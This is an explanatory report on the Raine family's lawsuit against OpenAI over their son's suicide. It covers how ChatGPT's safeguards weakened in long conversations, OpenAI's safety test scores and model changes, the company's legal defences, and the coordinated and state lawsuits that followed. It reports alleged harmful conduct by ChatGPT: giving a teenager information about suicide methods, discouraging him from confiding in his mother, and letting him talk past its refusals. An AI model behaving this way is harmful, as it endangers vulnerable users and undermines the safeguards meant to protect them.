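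One argument for ending the conversation, or handing it over to a human, is that ChatGPT could not see the person, phone someone or wait with them, as a friend could. It could only write another message, and each message was another chance for a dangerous reply. A chatbot that is available all night may also take the place of people who could help.

The parents cite an open letter that a group of clinicians published on 17 September 2025. It recommends that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and cannot provide the support the user needs, and by directing them to someone they trust or to 988. The letter supports referring users to human help more clearly than it supports the flat refusal that the parents want OpenAI to restore. OpenAI's sample answers also recommend trusted people and crisis lines, but one ends by offering to keep listening,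 whereas the clinicians want ChatGPT to say that it cannot provide the support needed.

A chatbot could refuse all questions about suicide methods and still keep talking long enough to help the user reach a person, but ChatGPT had no reliable way to connect users with one. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it sent conversations about plans to harm others to human reviewers, who could involve the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

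### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In the same post, OpenAI made the admission that the parents quote most, that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

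OpenAI did not explain the cause. A likely one is that the tone of a long, intimate exchange can outweigh what the model learned from shorter training examples. ChatGPT also cuts down conversations that grow too long for the model to process, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, according to the February 2025 Model Spec. A user's first mention of suicide could be among the parts it drops.

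As evidence of this effect, the parents cite GPT-4o's scores in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the successor model. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions and 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. These scores measure how often the model avoided an unsafe answer, as judged by another language model, though the parents describe them as success rates for "identifying" self-harm content.

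The multi-turn test was also harder in other ways. OpenAI's recent models scored almost perfectly on the old test, so the company designed the new one "to be more challenging" and expected lower scores. The drop of 26.5 percentage points therefore does not measure the effect of conversation length alone. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to ask the same questions early and late in otherwise similar conversations.

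But a harder test doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's result, because other models did better on it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a report on two models that anyone can download, gives these scores:

| Model | Old test, self-harm | Multi-turn test, suicidal intent | Multi-turn test, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 86.2% | 90.1% |
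| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

GPT-4o and o4-mini both had perfect scores on the old test. On the new one, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers about self-harm instructions 26.5% of the time, compared with 9.9% for o4-mini. GPT-4o therefore had a particular weakness that the old test did not detect. The other three models reason at length before they answer, which may have helped them.

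These scores are weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew while Adam was alive. The company published them in August 2025, and it generally tests the latest version of a model for its reports, which may have differed from the one Adam used in March. The GPT-5 report came out on 7 August, almost three weeks before Adam's parents sued, although they say OpenAI admitted the problem with long conversations only after their lawsuit exposed its testing. OpenAI said it had "learned over time" about the problem but gave no date, so internal test results from before April 2025 would be much stronger evidence.

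The parents cite the weakness in long conversations as proof of a defect, but they also call it a "distraction" from the missing refusal rule. They say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in the first exchange of a conversation. If the transcripts confirm this, conversation length cannot fully explain the missing warnings, and stronger safeguards for long conversations would not have been enough.

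### What OpenAI changed

In August 2025, before the lawsuit, OpenAI added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5's training included "safe completions", in which the model gives a partial or general answer when a detailed one could be dangerous. The Model Spec later adopted the same idea. In April 2025 it referred to requests that needed "refusal or extra caution" (OpenAI, 2025), and by 27 October OpenAI had changed this to "refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025). The new wording did not restore the general refusal that the parents wanted.

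A week after the parents sued, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). According to an October 2025 document from OpenAI, parents cannot read a teenager's conversations by default, but they may receive an alert in rare cases, when OpenAI's software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults nominate a person to receive such an alert, as *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes.

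These measures meet some of the parents' demands in part:

| The parents' demand | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| Verify users' ages | Altman promised wider "age-gating" from December 2025 |
| Require parental consent and provide controls | Optional controls |
| Tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts in rare cases, after human review |
| Refuse questions about methods in a way users can't get around | Further training, with better but imperfect test scores |
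| End conversations about methods automatically | Training to calm the conversation and guide users to help |

In their amended complaint, the parents call the changes "cosmetic". They object that the controls work only if parents find them and switch them on, and they cite a Washington Post reporter who got around them within minutes. They also say that none of the eight members of OpenAI's new advisory council on well-being is an expert in suicide prevention, and that GPT-4o was still available to minors in October 2025. They say the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. This is too broad, since OpenAI described alerts that month that would cover some children who mention suicide, though not all.

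On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He also promised a version that would behave more like "what people liked about 4o". Raine's parents see this as a return to the qualities that harmed their son. Altman said ChatGPT would act like a friend only if users wanted it to, but a lonely teenager might well want that.

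### How later models performed

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model again on 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that more than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, and that it made responses that fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less frequent. The Decoder reported OpenAI's figures for responses about suicide: the acceptable share rose from 77% to 91%, and the model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

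The self-harm scores improved less consistently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October update raised the model's score from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions and from 87.4% to 93.3% on suicidal intent. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.1 shows the same 8.5-point gain on instructions between these two versions, but gives both a score of 89.3% on intent. The model therefore appears to have become better at refusing to give instructions, but its higher score on suicidal intent in the addendum may have come from variation in the test.

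OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so a score of 89% does not mean that 11% of ordinary conversations about suicide go wrong. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning version of that model, had become worse at handling self-harm requests that included images. This is a serious weakness, given the photographs Adam sent.

Before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI began testing its models in extended conversations about self-harm with simulated users, which were closer to Adam's conversations than earlier tests had been. In 2026 it also began giving ChatGPT short safety summaries of earlier conversations, so that it could recognise a risk that no single message revealed. The summaries address the parents' complaint that OpenAI's software scored Adam's messages one at a time. OpenAI says they improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on GPT-5.5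 Instant, but it designed the tests and measured the improvement itself.

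## OpenAI's defence and the court case up to December 2026

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. By then, fifteen months after Adam's parents sued, the court seems not to have ruled on the company's defences or set a trial date, and OpenAI seems not to have settled with the Raines.

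OpenAI listed those defences in its answer of 25 November 2025. Defendants usually include every argument they might want at trial in their answer, so OpenAI may never press some of these. OpenAI also disputed the parents' account of the chats and said GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The testing claim contradicts the parents' allegation that the launch was rushed, and OpenAI's testing records should show which side is right.

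### Causation and the law on suicide

OpenAI's main defence is that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". In an ordinary California injury case, the parents would only have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the harm, even if there were others. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would not defeat the claim by themselves. But California courts have treated suicide differently since *Tate v. Canonica* (1960).

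In that case, a widow alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband until he killed himself. The Court of Appeal said that defendants who intend to cause serious mental distress can be liable if the distress is a substantial factor in a suicide. If they were only negligent, the suicide normally counts as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, unless the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable suicidal impulse.

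This is a serious obstacle to the parents' negligence claims. OpenAI can argue that Adam thought about suicide for months and understood what he was doing. The parents can point to four reported attempts in two weeks as evidence that he had lost control, but they would also need experts to show that ChatGPT caused or worsened his condition.

The rule also gives the parents a reason besides punitive damages to allege intentional misconduct, as they did in October 2025. If they could prove the kind of intent described in *Tate*, they would face the easier test. They accuse OpenAI of deliberately weakening a safeguard to keep people talking, but that differs from intending to cause anyone distress.

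Adam's parents could also overcome *Tate* by showing that OpenAI had a duty to protect him from himself. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could find a hospital negligent over the suicide of a patient in its care. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), it refused to impose a duty to prevent suicide on pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man. ChatGPT had no custody of Adam and no medical role, so it looks more like the pastors than the hospital. The parents' best reply is that the pastors were accused of doing too little, whereas ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. If a court accepts this distinction, what ChatGPT told Adam will matter more than any failure to refer him to a crisis line.

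OpenAI could also cite *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which the Court of Appeal rejected a suit by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The court relied on free speech and the lack of foreseeable risk to that listener, and contrasted a recording with a radio station that urges its audience on in real time. The comparison is weak because ChatGPT was answering one teenager who had told it about his plans.

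None of these was a defective-product case, so a judge will have to decide whether the *Tate* rule limits strict liability at all. That decision could determine which of the parents' claims reach a jury.

### Misuse and the terms of use

OpenAI says that if ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death, it was because he misused it. According to NBC News, the company cited three of its rules: users under 18 need a parent's consent, nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and nobody may bypass its safety measures.

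Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse excuses a manufacturer only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's rules weaken this defence, because OpenAI must have foreseen a use in order to forbid it. OpenAI had also written sample answers for users who asked about suicide.

OpenAI's argument that Adam bypassed its safeguards is stronger, because he allegedly did so on purpose. Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", and the parents blame ChatGPT's own replies for the evasion. A jury would have to decide whether the product was defective because a 16-year-old could talk his way past a safeguard.

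The terms of use also say that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk" and that users should not treat it as their only source of facts. OpenAI cites this as a limit on its liability. But California's Family Code lets minors cancel most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, and if a minor dies first, his heirs or personal representative can cancel them. Adam's parents could therefore probably cancel his agreement with OpenAI. The company might argue that he accepted the terms by continuing to use the service, which has persuaded some courts when minors objected to a website's rules on where to sue.

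Even a binding contract would not help OpenAI much. California courts do not let companies contract out of liability for fraud, wilful injury or gross negligence, and a manufacturer cannot use standard terms to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer. This looks like the weakest defence in OpenAI's answer. The consent rule may even hurt OpenAI. The parents allege that ChatGPT had stored Adam's age in its memory, so OpenAI would have to explain why it let him continue without checking for consent.

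### Shared blame

OpenAI also blames Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". These are arguments about comparative fault, a rule under which a jury divides responsibility by percentage. California applies the rule to strict product liability as well as negligence, and the jury can assign a share to people who have not been sued.

The effect on damages could be large. Suppose a jury valued the loss of Adam's companionship at $10 million and put 60% of the blame on OpenAI, 25% on Adam and 15% on other people. OpenAI would pay $6 million. For financial losses, such as funeral costs, Adam's 25% would still be deducted, but OpenAI could have to pay all of the remaining 75%. The California Supreme Court held in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) that people who commit intentional torts cannot reduce their share of non-financial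 damages in this way, so the amount OpenAI owes could also depend on whether it acted intentionally.

A jury would compare Adam's care for himself with that of a child of the same age, intelligence and experience, which should keep his percentage of fault down. The word "obvious" is also risky for OpenAI. Adam's family saw only that he was quieter and had left school for online lessons, while ChatGPT received direct statements that he wanted to die. If the signs were obvious to his family, it is hard to argue that they were not obvious from what he told ChatGPT.

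### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 so that websites would not be liable as publishers for what their users post. It protects an online service from claims that treat it as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

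So a court would have to decide who created ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI can argue that the model learned from other people's writing and responded to what Adam typed. That argument might work for a reply that only reproduced someone else's web page, but it is much less convincing for the remark about Adam's brother, which nobody else had written. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have said it does not cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but their views do not bind a court.

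The parents could also argue that Section 230 does not protect OpenAI's design choices, regardless of who wrote the replies. People suing technology companies increasingly make this argument, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI chose to include the memory feature and not to make conversations end automatically. It could respond that these features did harm only through the replies, and a judge might find it difficult to separate the features from the replies.

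### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Strict product liability does not apply to services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review. The description is partly justified, because ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user and OpenAI can change it at any time. But OpenAI offers the same design to hundreds of millions of people who cannot inspect it, and courts made manufacturers strictly liable largely because they sold mass-produced goods to people in that position.

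Courts have reached different answers on similar technology:

| Case | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (California, 2023) | Facebook is more like a service, so the negligent design claim fails |
| Social media addiction litigation (federal court in California, 2023) | Judge each feature separately instead of the platform as a whole |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (federal court in Florida, 2025) | A chatbot is a product where the claims concern its design features |

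*Garcia* is the case closest to the Raines'. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims continue. The company had argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In July she refused to let the company appeal early.

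The ruling gives the Raines limited help. Conway is a federal trial judge in Florida, so her decision does not bind a California court, and she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She did not decide whether Section 230 protected Character Technologies, because the company had not asked her to dismiss the case on that ground. No jury will hear the case and no appeals court will review her reasoning in it, because Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, on terms they did not publish.

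OpenAI could also win on the product question and still face a trial. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims in a California proceeding that groups lawsuits against social media companies, but she allowed a negligence claim to continue. The Raines could also pursue a negligence claim, though they would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless and overcome *Tate*.

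Even if ChatGPT is a product, the parents must identify what is wrong with its design. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote that developers do not know precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. That makes it hard to trace a harmful sentence to a particular design decision. This is less of a problem for the parents' complaints about age checks, alerts to parents and the automatic ending of conversations, since ordinary software could provide all three.

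### The Senate hearing and the memorial records

On 16 September 2025, before OpenAI had answered the lawsuit, Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Megan Garcia. He said that ChatGPT had changed from a homework helper into a confidant and then a "suicide coach", and he called on OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o if it could not guarantee the model's safety. The same day, OpenAI announced plans to estimate users' ages and treat teenagers differently. Raine's testimony made the case much better known, but a court had yet to test his account against the transcripts.

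A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the family for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, along with any videos, photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. OpenAI had a legal reason to look for people who knew Adam, since it blames other causes and other people for his death. His friends may also know what he told them. But OpenAI could have asked for the names of people close to him without asking for the eulogies.

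In December 2025 OpenAI said it would be "only seeking information that's relevant to the case". It did not say whether it had dropped the request, and there seems to be no public ruling on it.

### From one lawsuit to 33

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Fortune (2025) reported that the suits concerned six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey, and that four of the seven had died by suicide. The other three are alive and say that ChatGPT caused or reinforced their delusions.

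The suits use many of the Raines' arguments about GPT-4o. In the four over deaths, the families also argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Raines use that law only in their unfair-competition claim. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human took over. If true, this would be worse than a missing referral, because he might have waited for help that was not coming.

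On 14 November the lawyers for the seven suits asked for a coordinated proceeding, which puts similar California cases before one judge. They wanted to include the Raines' case and argued that OpenAI would probably raise the same defences in all eight. They expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, many of them relevant to every case.

OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had sued over a killing in Connecticut. The Raines had filed more than two months before anyone else, so they probably had the most to lose from waiting for the others. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. He paused all the cases, including challenges to the complaints and motions about evidence, until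 a trial judge took over. OpenAI had already asked for a pause, so Murphy cancelled the hearing on that request as unnecessary.

Reports differ on how many cases Murphy coordinated. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 after the hearing on 30 January, but his order lists 12. The thirteenth is probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's suit, which he left out because the court had no information that the lawyers had given proper notice of it. Mealey's' *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that the Judicial Council, which oversees California's courts, had agreed to an initial batch of 10.

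Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431. On 4 August 2026, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that he had approved four lead lawyers for the families, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. He warned the lawyers to avoid "undue disagreement or delay" and said he would change the team if they could not cooperate. This early organisational step came almost a year after the Raines sued.

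By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal. One of the newer ones was filed by the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Adam. The coordinated cases remain separate and need not be tried together, and each family must still prove what happened to its own relative. But a ruling from Schulman on Section 230 or the product question could affect all 33.

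Another court may answer these questions first. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, and his estate sued OpenAI in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that on 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a related case in state court was not enough reason to dismiss the suit. If he rules on OpenAI's main defences, Schulman would not have to follow the decision, but both sides would cite it.

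### State lawsuits and new laws

State governments have since brought their own cases. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states also allege that GPT-4o-style sycophancy builds dependency and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

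The states' suits avoid some of the hardest parts of the Raines' case. A state that accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety does not generally have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so *Tate* matters much less. Section 230 is also a weak defence to a claim about the company's own advertising. The states may therefore get a judgment against OpenAI before the families do, though it would not determine why Adam died.

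Adam's death also became part of the argument for a California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill in January, before Adam died. After the Raines sued, he wrote to every member of the legislature about the case and urged them to pass the bill. The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referring them to crisis services. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, too late for the Raines to use it against OpenAI.
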